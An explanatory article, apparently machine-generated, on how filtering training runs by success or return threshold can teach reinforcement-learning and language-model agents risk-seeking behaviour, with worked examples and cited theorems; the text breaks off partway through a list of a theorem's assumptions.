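# Imitating only successful runs: when it teaches an agent to gamble

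## Training agents only on runs that succeeded

Filtered behaviour cloning is a way to train an agent, a program that works towards a goal by taking one action after another. Developers let the agent attempt many tasks, throw away the failed attempts, and train it to imitate the rest. When the agent is a language model, they mostly call this rejection sampling fine-tuning. The method is simple and very common. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) finds the same procedure under several names in language model training, tool use, robotics and reinforcement learning. But many tasks depend partly on chance, so some of the remaining attempts succeeded by luck, and an agent that imitates them may learn to take bad risks.

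Suppose a coding agent can repair a bug in two ways. It can trace the fault through the program, which works eight times in ten, or guess at a patch from the error message alone, which works one time in ten. It tries each method on 100 bugs, and the developers keep only the attempts that ended in a working program, which are 80 traces and 10 guesses. Both methods have a perfect record in this training set. The 90 failed guesses are gone, and nothing marks the 10 successful ones as lucky. The ratio of 80 to 10 still gives some information about which method is better, but the training set contains no information about what the failures did, such as whether a wrong patch left the bug in place or wiped a customer's database.

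### Runs, policies and risk

A *run* is the sequence of situations, actions and results in one complete attempt at a task (most papers call it a "trajectory"). A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. The *behaviour policy*, π₀, is the policy that produced the runs the agent learns from. It is often an earlier version of the agent, but it can also be a stronger model used as a teacher. The *return* of a run is the total reward the agent collects in it. A reward is a number that the environment or a grader gives, sometimes after every action and sometimes only at the end.

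An environment is *stochastic* if the same action in the same situation can lead to different results. A slot machine is stochastic, while a fixed maze is deterministic. Russo points out that writing text is deterministic, because choosing a word simply adds it to the text so far. The environment becomes stochastic once a language model queries live websites or deals with customers.

Suppose an agent has a single choice between a safe action, which always earns 5 points, and a risky action, which earns 40 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. A *risk-neutral* agent ranks actions by their average return, so it takes the safe one. A *risk-seeking* agent prefers the more variable action even when its average return is lower, so it takes the risky one. Gambling, in this sense, means giving up an average of one point per run for a chance at 40. If the risky action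 earned 60 points instead, its average would be 6, and taking it would not be gambling because a risk-neutral agent would take it too.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for the highest average return. Many of its methods estimate a *value function*, which is the average return to expect from a situation or from an action taken in it. Estimating that average requires bad outcomes as well as good ones. Filtered training removes the bad outcomes before learning starts, which is why people suspect it teaches agents to gamble.

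### The training loop

The procedure usually goes like this:

1. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, often several times each and with some randomness in its choices, so that the attempts differ.
2. A grader labels each finished run. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key, or a reward model (a second network that scores how good an output is).
3. The developers discard the runs that fall short.
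4. They train the policy on the rest by supervised learning. For every action in a kept run, training raises the probability of that action given everything that came before it.
5. The updated policy becomes the new behaviour policy, and the loop starts again.

Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, use almost exactly this loop, which they call expert iteration, to train agents that manipulate DNA constructs and search the scientific literature. They keep every run whose return exceeds a set value, add it to a growing store, and retrain on the whole store each round. Their small starting model could not produce successful runs, so they had to seed the store with demonstrations.

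Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into a related limit in *STaR*. They had a language model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that led to a correct answer, and fine-tuned on it, starting from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. A question the model never gets right adds no training data. For these questions, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that leads to it, and added that reasoning to the training set without the hint.

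Two details of step 4 bear on luck. *ActICL* (2026), which trains an agent to gather its own context before it answers a question, computes the training loss only on tokens the model wrote and treats tool outputs and images as context. This is sensible, but the agent learns which action came before a good result without learning how often that result follows. The agent also learns to imitate the whole run, including its mistakes. JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* describes a coding agent that fixed its bug but also opened an irrelevant file and started editing before it had reproduced the fault. The usual filter keeps both mistakes in the training set along with the fix.

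With unlimited runs and a model able to fit them perfectly, step 4 would produce what Russo calls the success-conditioned policy:

π₊(a | s) = P(the agent takes a, given that it is in s, follows π₀, and the run ends in success)

This policy acts as the behaviour policy did on the occasions when it went on to succeed. It takes each action with a probability equal to the share of successes that contained the action, whereas a value function estimates the share of attempts with the action that succeeded. Only the first share depends on how often the behaviour policy tried the action. This exact form is called *success conditioning*, and real training only approximates it.

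### Four filters

A *success filter* is any rule that selects runs for training based on how they ended. Developers use four kinds, and which one they choose matters a good deal.

The simplest option is a **yes-or-no success label**, based on, for example, whether the answer matches the key or the software passes all its tests. Zelikman and colleagues use this kind of label. Narrow passes and brilliant ones both enter the training set and are treated the same.

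A **fixed score threshold** applies where returns take many values. Narayanan and colleagues write the rule as R > ρ, where R is the run's return and ρ is a number chosen in advance. The rule labels each run as a success or a failure, and the label depends on the choice of ρ. In the pair of gambles, the safe action earns 5 points, which counts as a success if ρ is 3 but not if ρ is 10.

A **top fraction or best of n** rule selects runs by comparing them with each other. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the highest scorer. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every reward would not change the selection, and one response is always kept, however poor the batch. The ranking can also cover a whole data set. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) includes a comparison method, percentile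 behaviour cloning, that imitates only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the data by return. Runs from different starting points are then ranked against each other.

**Return conditioning** trains a model on all runs, good and bad, to predict each action from the situation and the return that followed. To use the model, the developers request a high return, and it supplies the actions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed the method as upside-down reinforcement learning, because the return moves from the network's output to its input. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built the first working version, and Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, proposed a closely related method at the same time. Chen and colleagues then implemented the idea with the transformer architecture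 of GPT language models. After each action, their system subtracts the reward just received from the requested return, so the request always equals the return still to be earned. In their introductory example, the task is to find the shortest path through a fixed graph, with a reward of −1 for every step. They train the model only on random walks, yet when they ask for the highest possible return, it puts together shortest paths.

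Requesting a return R filters past runs at the moment of use, by picking out those that achieved R. This is clearest in the version that Srivastava and colleagues give for small problems, where counting can replace the neural network. It takes all stretches of past runs that started in situation s, lasted h steps and earned exactly R, and sets the probability of action a to the fraction of them that began with a. If the only returns are 1 for success and 0 for failure, requesting 1 is the same as filtering by the yes-or-no label. Unlike counting, a neural network can also respond to requests for returns that no past run reached.

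The four can be combined. For example, Srivastava and colleagues request a return and also train only on the best runs seen so far.

### How common the practice is

Language model developers mostly took up the first three filters, in STaR and RAFT and later in large production systems. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training in which Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to a prompt and had a reward model select the best; for mathematics, the team filtered solutions by whether the answer was correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) places a stage of rejection sampling and supervised fine-tuning between two stages of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, GRPO, samples a group of 16 answers to the same question, compares each with the group's average, and pushes the model towards the better answers and away from the worse. Failed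 answers therefore contribute to training in the reinforcement learning stages, but the rejection sampling stage discards them. How other developers set up rejection sampling is harder to establish because, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) remarks, the literature documents the details poorly.

Agents that use tools came somewhat later. Meta left rejection sampling out of Llama 3's tool-use training because it saw no gains on its tool benchmarks. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless lists at least nine fine-tuning methods that filter runs by feedback from the environment. JetBrains Research now calls discarding failed runs standard practice when a small model learns from a stronger one. It cites SWE-smith, a collection of agent runs on software tasks, whose makers dropped about 61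 per cent of the runs they collected.

As an example of the current scale, *Marathoner* (2026) had one model, Kimi K3, attempt 53,000 tasks through three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. A run earned a reward of 1 if its result passed every unit test and 0 otherwise. *Marathoner* then trained a much smaller model on the 40,820 runs that passed. If Kimi K3 attempted every task at least once in each harness, at most about a quarter of its runs passed. The test environments had network access, so the same command could return different results on different runs.

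*WEFT* (2026) filters individual tasks rather than whole runs. Its teacher model works through a chain of tasks. When an attempt fails, the system discards it, restores the database and files to their earlier state, and retries the task, up to a set limit. The system then joins the successful attempts into one continuous run for training. This keeps a lot of good work that a filter on whole runs would discard, but a task that passed on its last permitted retry looks the same in the training data as one that passed on the first attempt.

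### Good actions or lucky ones

Developers know that an agent can reach a correct answer by a lucky guess. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical machines, samples four attempts per question and favours questions on which the surviving attempts agree, on the grounds that agreement suggests sound reasoning more than a lucky guess. Zelikman and colleagues found that when chance alone produces many correct answers, poor reasoning gets into the training set. In both cases the luck is in the agent's guess, and the same answer to the same question would be right again. A stochastic environment adds a second kind of luck, because the same action can produce different results.

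The inventors of return conditioning saw this second problem from the beginning. To keep an agent from being "misled by a few lucky past experiences", Schmidhuber suggests training it on expected rewards instead of observed ones. Srivastava and colleagues state that their way of choosing which return to request assumes that the agent can repeat past returns with high probability, and that it does not carry over to arbitrarily stochastic environments. Russo attributes the problem to the selection itself, because choosing successful runs selects for luck in the environment as well as good actions, and a policy that imitates the actions cannot reproduce the luck.

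There is support both for the view that the filter selects good actions and for the view that it selects lucky ones. Russo proves that exact success conditioning cannot lower the success rate, but other researchers have published a small gambling game in which asking the agent for a high return leads it to the worse bet. In the pair of gambles, the best run in any large data set is one in which the risky action scored 40 points, even though that action is worse on average. Keeping that run does little harm if the safe runs also stay in the training set in their proper numbers. Whether they do depends on where the developers set the threshold for success and on whether runs compete for a place. A separate issue is that the run that scored 40 points shows none of the losses from the nine runs that scored nothing.

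## Imitating successes when success is the whole aim

When a task can only succeed or fail, and developers care about nothing else, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an action's average return is its chance of success. Let Q(s, a) be the chance that a run succeeds if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows the behaviour policy. Let V(s) be the chance of success if the agent follows the behaviour policy from s onwards. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) across actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in s.

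By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy gives each action the chance that the behaviour policy takes it and succeeds, divided by the chance that it succeeds at all:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s)

So the filter multiplies each action's old probability by its chance of success and divides by the average chance, V. Actions that succeed more often than average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. In the bug-fixing example, tracing works 80 per cent of the time and guessing 10 per cent, and the agent tries them equally often, so V is 45 per cent. The filter raises the probability of tracing from 50 to 89 per cent and cuts guessing to 11 per cent, which raises the success rate from 45 to 72 per cent. The ten lucky guesses do enter the training set, but that is the right number for a method that works one time in ten, because the filter keeps an action only as often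 as it succeeds.

In this setting, there is also no outcome better than success to gamble for. Any agent that prefers success to failure therefore does best to choose the action most likely to succeed, whether or not it likes risk.

### An improvement that is also a failure

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for return conditioning, with the chance of the requested return in place of the chance of success, then uses it to construct cases where the method does badly. In the third example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε, but the behaviour policy tries it only with probability ε. The bad action succeeds with probability ε, and the behaviour policy tries it with probability 1 − ε.

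Set ε to 0.1 and collect 10,000 runs. The policy tries the good action 1,000 times and succeeds 900 times. It tries the bad action 9,000 times and also succeeds 900 times. The training set therefore contains equal numbers of the two, and the new policy picks each half the time. If the developers now collect fresh runs with the new policy and filter again, the good action pulls ahead:

| Policy | Takes the good action | Success rate |
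|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 10% | 0.18 |
| After one round | 50% | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 90% | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 99% | 0.89 |

The fresh runs are essential. Filtering the original 10,000 a second time would produce the same 900 and 900.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues count the first round as a failure because they judge a method by whether it finds the best policy when it has unlimited data and a model that can fit anything. The best policy here always takes the good action and succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the filtered policy falls short by 40 percentage points. Requesting a different return does not help, because the only other return is 0. Filtering discards the failures, so it loses the number of times each action was tried. A method that estimates a value function would find the best policy from the same unfiltered runs, because it would compare 900 successes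 in 1,000 tries with 900 in 9,000.

Russo instead compares the new policy with the old one, and a rise in success rate from 0.18 to 0.50 in one round is a large improvement. Both readings are correct, and which matters more depends on whether the developers will collect new runs. If they filter a fixed data set once, they get a success rate of 0.50 from data that could have given them 0.90. On either reading, the new policy has not learned to gamble. It still takes the bad action half the time because the old one took it nine times in ten.

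### Why the success rate cannot fall

For a single choice, the proof takes one line. The new success rate is the average of Q under the new policy, and substituting the formula for π₊ gives

new success rate = Σ π₀(a | s) Q(s, a)² / V(s) = V(s) + Var(Q) / V(s)

where Var(Q) is the variance of the success chances over the actions that the behaviour policy takes. A variance is never negative, so the success rate cannot fall. It rises whenever the policy takes actions that differ in their chance of success. In the example with ε = 0.1, the variance is 0.0576, and dividing by 0.18 gives the gain of 0.32.

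In a longer run, an agent that uses the new policy for its first action and the old one afterwards is at least as likely to succeed as one that uses the old policy throughout, by the argument above. The same holds if it uses the new policy for two actions, then three, and so on to the end of the run. Russo uses this standard argument to prove that exact success conditioning never lowers the chance of success from any situation. The result holds however random the environment is, because Q(s, a) already averages over everything that might happen after the action.

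Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues had already proved in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) that the same update never lowers the average return, and they also tied the improvement to the variance of the action values. They studied the update as reward-weighted regression, in which an agent imitates its past actions in proportion to the return that followed, and traced the idea to Dayan and Hinton (1997). Russo adds an exact account of how far the policy moves and what it gains.

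The account depends on a quantity that Russo calls action-influence:

I(s) = Var(Q) / V(s)²

It measures how much the policy's own random choice of action affects the outcome, relative to the average chance of success. If the policy always takes the same action, or if all its actions work equally well, action-influence is zero. Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation:

(average Q under π₊ − V) / V = χ²(π₊ ‖ π₀) = I(s)

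The left term is the relative improvement from using the new policy to choose this one action. The middle term is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. It is the sum, over all actions, of the squared change in probability divided by the old probability. With ε = 0.1, the good action contributes 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and the bad one 0.4² / 0.9 ≈ 0.18, for a total of 1.78. The relative improvement is 0.32 / 0.18, which is also 1.78.

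The equality leads to a second description of the filter, as a *trust-region* method. Such methods look for the largest improvement that existing data predict, but limit how far the policy may move, because the predictions become unreliable far from the data. TRPO and PPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, belong to this family. Russo proves that success conditioning is the exact solution of

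maximise L(π) subject to Σ d⁺(s) χ²(π ‖ π₀) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) I(s)

where both sums run over situations. L(π) is the predicted improvement: the average of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the actions that π would take, summed over situations according to how often the behaviour policy visits them. The weight d⁺(s) is the average number of visits to s in a successful run. In TRPO, developers choose the limit on movement themselves. Here the data set it, and the limit is the total action-influence.

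The chi-squared divergence divides by the old probability, so it heavily penalises moving towards rare actions. Suppose the agent takes some action once in 1,000 runs, the action always succeeds, and the average success rate is 50 per cent. One round raises the action's probability to 2 in 1,000. TRPO instead restricts movement by penalising a policy for dropping actions it used to take. The success filter can drop actions freely, but no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of 1/V(s) in one round. On easy tasks, this means probabilities can grow only slightly. On a task that the agent solves one time in 100, the factor can be as high as 100.

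When action-influence is small, success conditioning barely changes the policy. Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behaviour policy picks each machine half the time and wins at a rate of 0.5. After exact success conditioning, it picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and its success rate rises to 0.50005. The best policy wins at a rate of 0.505, so one round closes 1 per cent of the gap.

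This failure is harmless, and developers can detect it in advance. Because the size of the model's change equals its improvement, they can estimate the gain by comparing the old and new models' action probabilities in the situations that arise in successful runs. This requires no new attempts or labels. Russo leaves open how well the estimate works in large-scale training.

### The policy gradient without the failures

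With a yes-or-no reward, discarding failures differs little from ordinary reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the basic policy gradient method. For each run, it computes the change in the network's parameters that would make the run's actions more likely, multiplies that change by the run's return, and averages over all runs. A failed run has a return of 0, so in plain REINFORCE the agent's actions in that run don't affect the update. REINFORCE is still risk-neutral because it aims at the average return, so ignoring failures is not enough to teach an agent to gamble.

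Russo states the connection as an identity. At the moment when training on the successful runs begins,

direction of the imitation step = (1 / ρ) × gradient of ρ

where ρ is the overall success rate. The right-hand side is the REINFORCE step multiplied by a positive number, which only changes the step size. If the developers collect new runs after every step, filtered behaviour cloning is REINFORCE. If they take many steps on one batch, as they usually do, the two separate: the later steps keep heading for the π₊ of the policy that produced the batch.

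*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that dropping the failed runs makes training stable when developers reuse a batch. Training that pushes the model away from failed runs can lower their probability without limit, and the model can collapse. Removing those runs leaves an objective with an upper bound.

When there are many tasks, the training objective depends on how developers average the successful runs. If they pool all the successful runs, an easy task supplies more of them than a hard one, and the identity above holds for the success rate averaged over tasks. If they average the successful runs within each task first, every task with a success counts equally. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this second procedure follows the gradient of log p, where p is each task's success rate. That gradient is the gradient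 of p divided by p, so with unlimited attempts, a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time gets a weight of 100 and one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the objective for a limited number of attempts. With 16 attempts per task, the weight of 100 shrinks to about 15, because the model often produces no success on the hard task.

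Researchers disagree about whether to use the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats it as the principled objective and reports that training for it beat GRPO on every model and task in its tests. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it to the plain success rate, and they show that GRPO maximizes a different increasing function of p, close to the arcsine of its square root. The dispute matters little for gambling, because on any single task all these objectives have the same best policy, the one that succeeds most often. The objectives weight tasks differently, and the weights determine which ones a model with limited capacity learns first.

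### Repeating the filter

One round of the filter can leave a policy far from the best one, and Russo listed the effect of many rounds as an open problem. Brun and Sun (2026) answered much of it in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*. They prove that if each round is exact and uses the newest policy, the success rate converges to the highest rate possible using only actions the first policy already takes. Their result also covers tasks that give rewards along the way.

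For a single choice the behaviour over k rounds is easy to follow, because each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success and rescales:

π_k(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × Q(a)^k

The probability of choosing the best action eventually approaches 1, as long as it starts above zero. The speed depends on the ratio of the best action's success rate to the runner-up's. In the example with ε = 0.1 the ratio is 9, and three rounds are nearly enough. For the slot machines it is 1.02, and the formula gives 148 rounds to close 90 per cent of the gap and 265 to close 99 per cent. Brun and Sun prove that, for single choices, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best success rate (ε now stands for the remaining gap) grows at most like log(1/ε). When the two best actions are nearly equal, this bound becomes very large, and a second bound that grows like 1/ε is tighter.

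Their bound for longer tasks is much weaker. They assume discounting, so a reward loses value by a factor γ for each step it is delayed. The number of rounds then grows at most like 1/ε^p, where the exponent p can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that in the least favourable situation the best available action is worth 0.5 under the first policy, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The paper's formula then gives an exponent of about 98. Such a bound proves convergence but is useless for predicting the number of rounds, and Brun and Sun say that typical problems may go faster. Štrupl and colleagues had already shown that the gap eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, but they could not say when that phase begins.

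Standard planning methods need far fewer rounds, but they require a value for every action in every situation. Brun and Sun argue that imitation's slowness can be an advantage, because the policy never changes drastically and keeps some probability on every useful action it started with. This argument is reasonable for a robot or a customer service agent, where a sudden change of behaviour could do harm. It is less convincing when developers pay for every round of new runs and stop after five or six.

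Nothing similar makes up for the restriction to existing actions. The formula multiplies by the old probability, so an action with probability zero stays at zero. A coding agent that never opens a debugger will not learn to use one from its own successes, even if using one would solve every bug. Zelikman and colleagues met the same limit with questions their model never answered correctly, and developers have the same remedies, such as hints, demonstrations and stronger teachers.

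### Labels for returns between failure and success

Many tasks give scores rather than passes and failures. Russo shows how to turn a score into a yes-or-no label without changing the aim. The method rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then randomly labels each run a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. A run with a rescaled return of 0.3, for example, is labelled a success with probability 0.3. Under any policy, the chance of a success label equals the average rescaled return, so every theorem about success rates also applies to average returns.

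In the pair of gambles, dividing by 40 gives the safe runs, with their 5 points, a return of 0.125 and the winning risky runs a return of 1. From 100 attempts at each, the coin keeps about 12.5 safe runs and the 10 risky ones that won. The agent moves towards the safe action even though the training set includes every 40-point run and only one safe run in eight. If it began by choosing each action half the time, it now takes the safe one 56 per cent of the time, which raises its average return from 4.5 to 4.56. After ten rounds it takes the safe action 90 per cent of the time. A filter that always keeps the luckiest runs can therefore be risk-neutral, provided that it keeps the others in proportion to their returns.

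Instead of tossing coins, developers can keep every run and weight it by its rescaled return, which has the same effect on average with less noise. This is reward-weighted regression again. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the coin toss to prove the connection.

Rescaling requires developers to know the worst possible return and start the scale there, because a coin's probability of keeping a run can't be negative. Suppose that some other action could lose 100 points. On a scale from −100 to 40, the coin keeps on average 75 per cent of safe runs and 74.3 per cent of risky ones, so the safe action takes 230 rounds to reach 90 per cent instead of ten. The guarantee still holds, but a single very bad possible return leaves the filter with almost no effect in each round.

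Researchers have often sped it up by weighting each run by an exponential of its return. Štrupl and colleagues show that such transformations can change which policy is best. In the pair of gambles, if we measure returns in tens of points and weight each run by e raised to its return, a safe run gets a weight of 1.65. A risky run gets 54.6 if it wins and 1 if it loses, for an average of 6.36. After one round the agent takes the risky action 79 per cent of the time. It learns to gamble even though no run is thrown away, because the weights exaggerate the large wins.

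### Conditions of the guarantee

Russo's theorems describe exact success conditioning, so a trained model has to come close to it for them to apply. We can check this in deterministic environments, where an exact copy of π₊ would succeed every time on any task that the behaviour policy ever solves, because repeating the actions of a successful run repeats the success. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar result for return conditioning. A language model that writes text without tools acts in a deterministic environment, but one round of rejection sampling does not make it perfect, because it learns from a limited number of kept runs and has to generalise to questions it has not seen.

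Russo bounds the damage from an imperfect fit. If the trained model's imitation loss on successful runs exceeds the best possible loss by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most

√(M × Δ / 2)

M is 1 in deterministic environments and can be larger in stochastic ones, where successful runs may pass through luckier situations than the trained agent will meet. With M = 1 and Δ = 0.02, the success rate could be ten percentage points below the target. Δ adds up over the whole run, so a 1,000-token run reaches 0.02 with an average excess of only 0.00002 per token. For the two slot machines, the bound guarantees an improvement only if Δ is below 0.000000005. Where action-influence is small, ordinary training error can easily outweigh the gain and may lower the success rate.

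The theorem also compares the trained policy with π₀, the policy that produced the runs. When a small model learns from a stronger one, π₀ is the teacher. A student that imitated the successful runs perfectly would outperform the teacher, but one that copies them badly may do worse. The theorem does not compare the student with the same model before training.

The amount of data matters most for rare actions. If an agent tries an action in one run in 100 and the action succeeds half the time, a batch of 200 runs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no successful run with that action. A policy fitted exactly to such a batch will never try the action again, however much better it is than the alternatives. Neural networks rarely set a probability to exactly zero, which reduces the problem, but Russo notes that success conditioning has no built-in exploration and can stall on a poor policy.

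Finally, the label has to measure success at the task the agent was attempting. Eysenbach and colleagues examine a popular practice that breaks this condition, in which developers relabel a run that missed its goal as a success at whatever it did reach, then pool it with runs aimed at other goals. Filtering then improves on the agent's average behaviour across all goals, which can be much worse than how the agent already behaved when given one of those goals. In a simple example with two tasks, one round of this training lowers returns by about 13 per cent, and in some cases every further round makes things worse.

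A score threshold can break the condition too, and Russo finds that a high threshold can lower the average return. In the pair of gambles, every safe run counts as a failure if the threshold is 10 points. Conditioning on success then makes the agent take the risky action every time, which increases its chance of scoring more than 10, as the theorem guarantees.

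## Target scores and thresholds that favour risky actions

The theorem protects the chance of a success label. It protects the average return too if an action's chance of earning the label is proportional to its average return, as it is with yes-or-no returns. A score threshold breaks that proportion. Suppose developers keep every run that scores at least θ points. Exact filtering then produces the policy

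π_θ(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(return ≥ θ | s, a) / P(return ≥ θ | s)

This formula does not include average returns, so the filter ranks actions only by their chance of reaching θ. A run that misses θ by one point counts the same as a run that falls far below it.

When the choice is between a sure 5 points and a one-in-ten chance of 40, a threshold of 5 passes all the safe runs and a tenth of the risky ones. An agent that started with an even mix takes the safe action 91 per cent of the time after one round. With a threshold of 6 or 10, it takes the risky action every time.

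Thresholds can also make an agent too cautious. If the risky action paid 60 points, its average return would be 6 and a risk-neutral agent would prefer it. A threshold of 5 would still lead the agent to choose the safe action 91 per cent of the time, lowering its average return from 5.5 to 5.09.

### A sure 0.9 against a small chance of 1

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar pair of actions in their second example. The safe action always earns 1 − ε, and the gamble earns 1 with probability ε and otherwise nothing. With ε at 0.1, the agent chooses between a sure 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of 1. The behaviour policy picks each action half the time, so it averages 0.5.

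In 100 runs of each action, about ten runs score 1, and all of them are gambles. An agent that imitates only these runs gambles every time, so its average falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the safe action always scores 0.9. The coin labels of the previous section, which keep a run with probability equal to its return, would keep about 90 safe runs and 10 gambles. Imitating those would raise the average from 0.5 to about 0.82.

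A threshold of 0.9 does slightly better than the coin, because all 100 safe runs pass along with the 10 winning gambles, and the average score rises to 0.83. At a threshold of 0.91, only the 10 winning gambles pass, and the average drops to 0.1. Developers who raise the threshold slightly to get a better agent could therefore get a much worse one. They would not see this in the training loss, since the model can fit those 10 runs perfectly. The share of runs that pass doubles, from 5 to 10 per cent, so the theorem still holds, but for the pass rate rather than the average score.

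Further rounds at the same threshold add to the damage, because each one makes the safe action less likely. Brun and Sun's convergence result also applies here, so repeated filtering finds the policy with the highest chance of scoring 1, which is to gamble every time.

### Requesting an exact return

Return conditioning can make the same mistake even though its training data include all the failures. Training minimises −log π(a | s, g) for every action in every run, where g is the return that the run earned. If developers then request the return f(s) in situation s, a model trained on unlimited data follows the policy

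π_f(a | s) = π₀(a | s) × P(f(s) | s, a) / P(f(s) | s)

where P(f(s) | s, a) is the chance that a run earns exactly the requested return after action a. If returns vary continuously, the chance of any exact value is zero, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities.

In the example, the 90 losing gambles enter training with a return of 0. The model learns from them what runs with a return of 0 look like, but this does not affect what it does when asked for a return of 1. It gambles every time, just as if the developers had deleted the failures. Brandfonbrener and colleagues connect the formula to distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of returns that can follow an action. Return conditioning uses only one point of that distribution, the probability of the requested return,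 whereas an average depends on all of it.

Requesting a return of 0.9 would solve the problem, because only the safe action earns exactly 0.9. Developers can change the request without retraining the model, which is an advantage over a filter that has already discarded runs. But they have to know what to request, and the data contain returns of 0, 0.9 and 1 with nothing to mark 0.9 as the reliable one. In experiments with one return-conditioned method, Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried requests of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return. In this example, requesting the maximum selects the gamble, and no past run has a return of 0.8 or 1.2.

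*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that in a stochastic environment, requesting a high return favours actions whose returns have a high upper tail rather than a high average. It also warns that a request far above any past return forces the network to extrapolate, and training does not constrain what it does then. The survey reports that a much smaller network without a transformer matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of movement tasks. This suggests that the request matters more than the architecture, so changing the architecture is unlikely to stop the gambling.

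### A game with two gambles and a safe action

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, built the small gambling game mentioned at the start. The agent makes one choice among three actions, and the behaviour policy takes each a third of the time:

| Action | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
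| Safe action | Always 1 | 1 |

Suppose developers request a return of 1, the best average any policy can achieve. In 300 runs, about 50 small gambles and 100 safe actions earn exactly 1. The agent therefore takes the small gamble a third of the time and averages −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = −0.17. With 3 million runs, the counts rise to about 500,000 and 1 million, but the average is still −0.17, because more data makes the estimate of each share more precise without changing the shares. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on 100,000 steps of random play, its best average was −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.24 over three random seeds, which fits the calculation.

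No other requested return gives a better result. Only the large gamble can return 5, so an agent asked for 5 takes that gamble and averages −5. Requests for −6 and −15 also lead to gambles, because only gambles can produce negative returns.

Paster and colleagues analyse a single round. The payoffs also determine what happens if developers repeat the filter, with the same rule each time and fresh runs from the newest policy:

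| Runs kept in every round | Average after one round | Average after five rounds | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | −5 | −5 | Always the large gamble |
| Exactly 1 | −0.17 | 0.89 | Always the safe action |
| Exactly −6 | −2.5 | −2.5 | Always the small gamble |
| Exactly −15 | −5 | −5 | Always the large gamble |
| At least 1 | −1.38 | 0.72 | Always the safe action |
| At least −6 | −1.6 | −0.82 | Half small gambles, half safe actions |

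The targets of 1 and 5 fail in different ways, and only the target of 5 teaches the agent to gamble. The behaviour policy, which produced the training data, averages −2.17. An agent asked for 1 does much better than that even in the first round. It stops taking the large gamble and takes the safe action twice as often, but it takes the small gamble exactly as often as before because it hasn't yet learned enough to drop it. More rounds fix this. An agent asked for 5 does worse than the behaviour policy, and it remains worse after more rounds.

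A low threshold causes a milder problem. Every small gamble and every safe run scores at least −6, so the filter doesn't separate them, and the average score never rises above −0.75.

Paster and colleagues trace the failure to the selected runs, which misrepresent the odds. Half of all small gambles lose, but every small gamble in the runs that earned 1 won. They prove that an agent trained on unlimited data can achieve a requested outcome every time only if knowing that a run reached the outcome reveals nothing about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. Their remedy, ESPER, requests the average return of a group of similar runs instead.

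This explains why the agent can't earn 1 every time, but it doesn't predict whether filtering will help or harm. In the bug-fixing example, tracing also appears to work every time in the filtered data, yet filtering raises the success rate from 45 to 72 per cent. Russo attributes the harm to a success criterion that doesn't match the developers' aim, which accounts for both examples and for the difference between requesting 1 and requesting 5.

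### How much chance the method tolerates

As Paster and colleagues point out, most benchmarks for learning from fixed data hide these failures, because the tasks are deterministic or nearly so. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how close to deterministic an environment has to be for return conditioning to deliver what developers request. Their Theorem 1 covers runs of H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the highest possible return is H. It makes three assumptions:

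1. *Near-deterministic dynamics.* For every situation and action there is one predictable reward and one predictable next situation, and the chance that either turns out differently is at most ε. Starting situations can be as random as they like.
2. *Return coverage.* From every starting situation, the behaviour policy earns the requested return with probability at least α.
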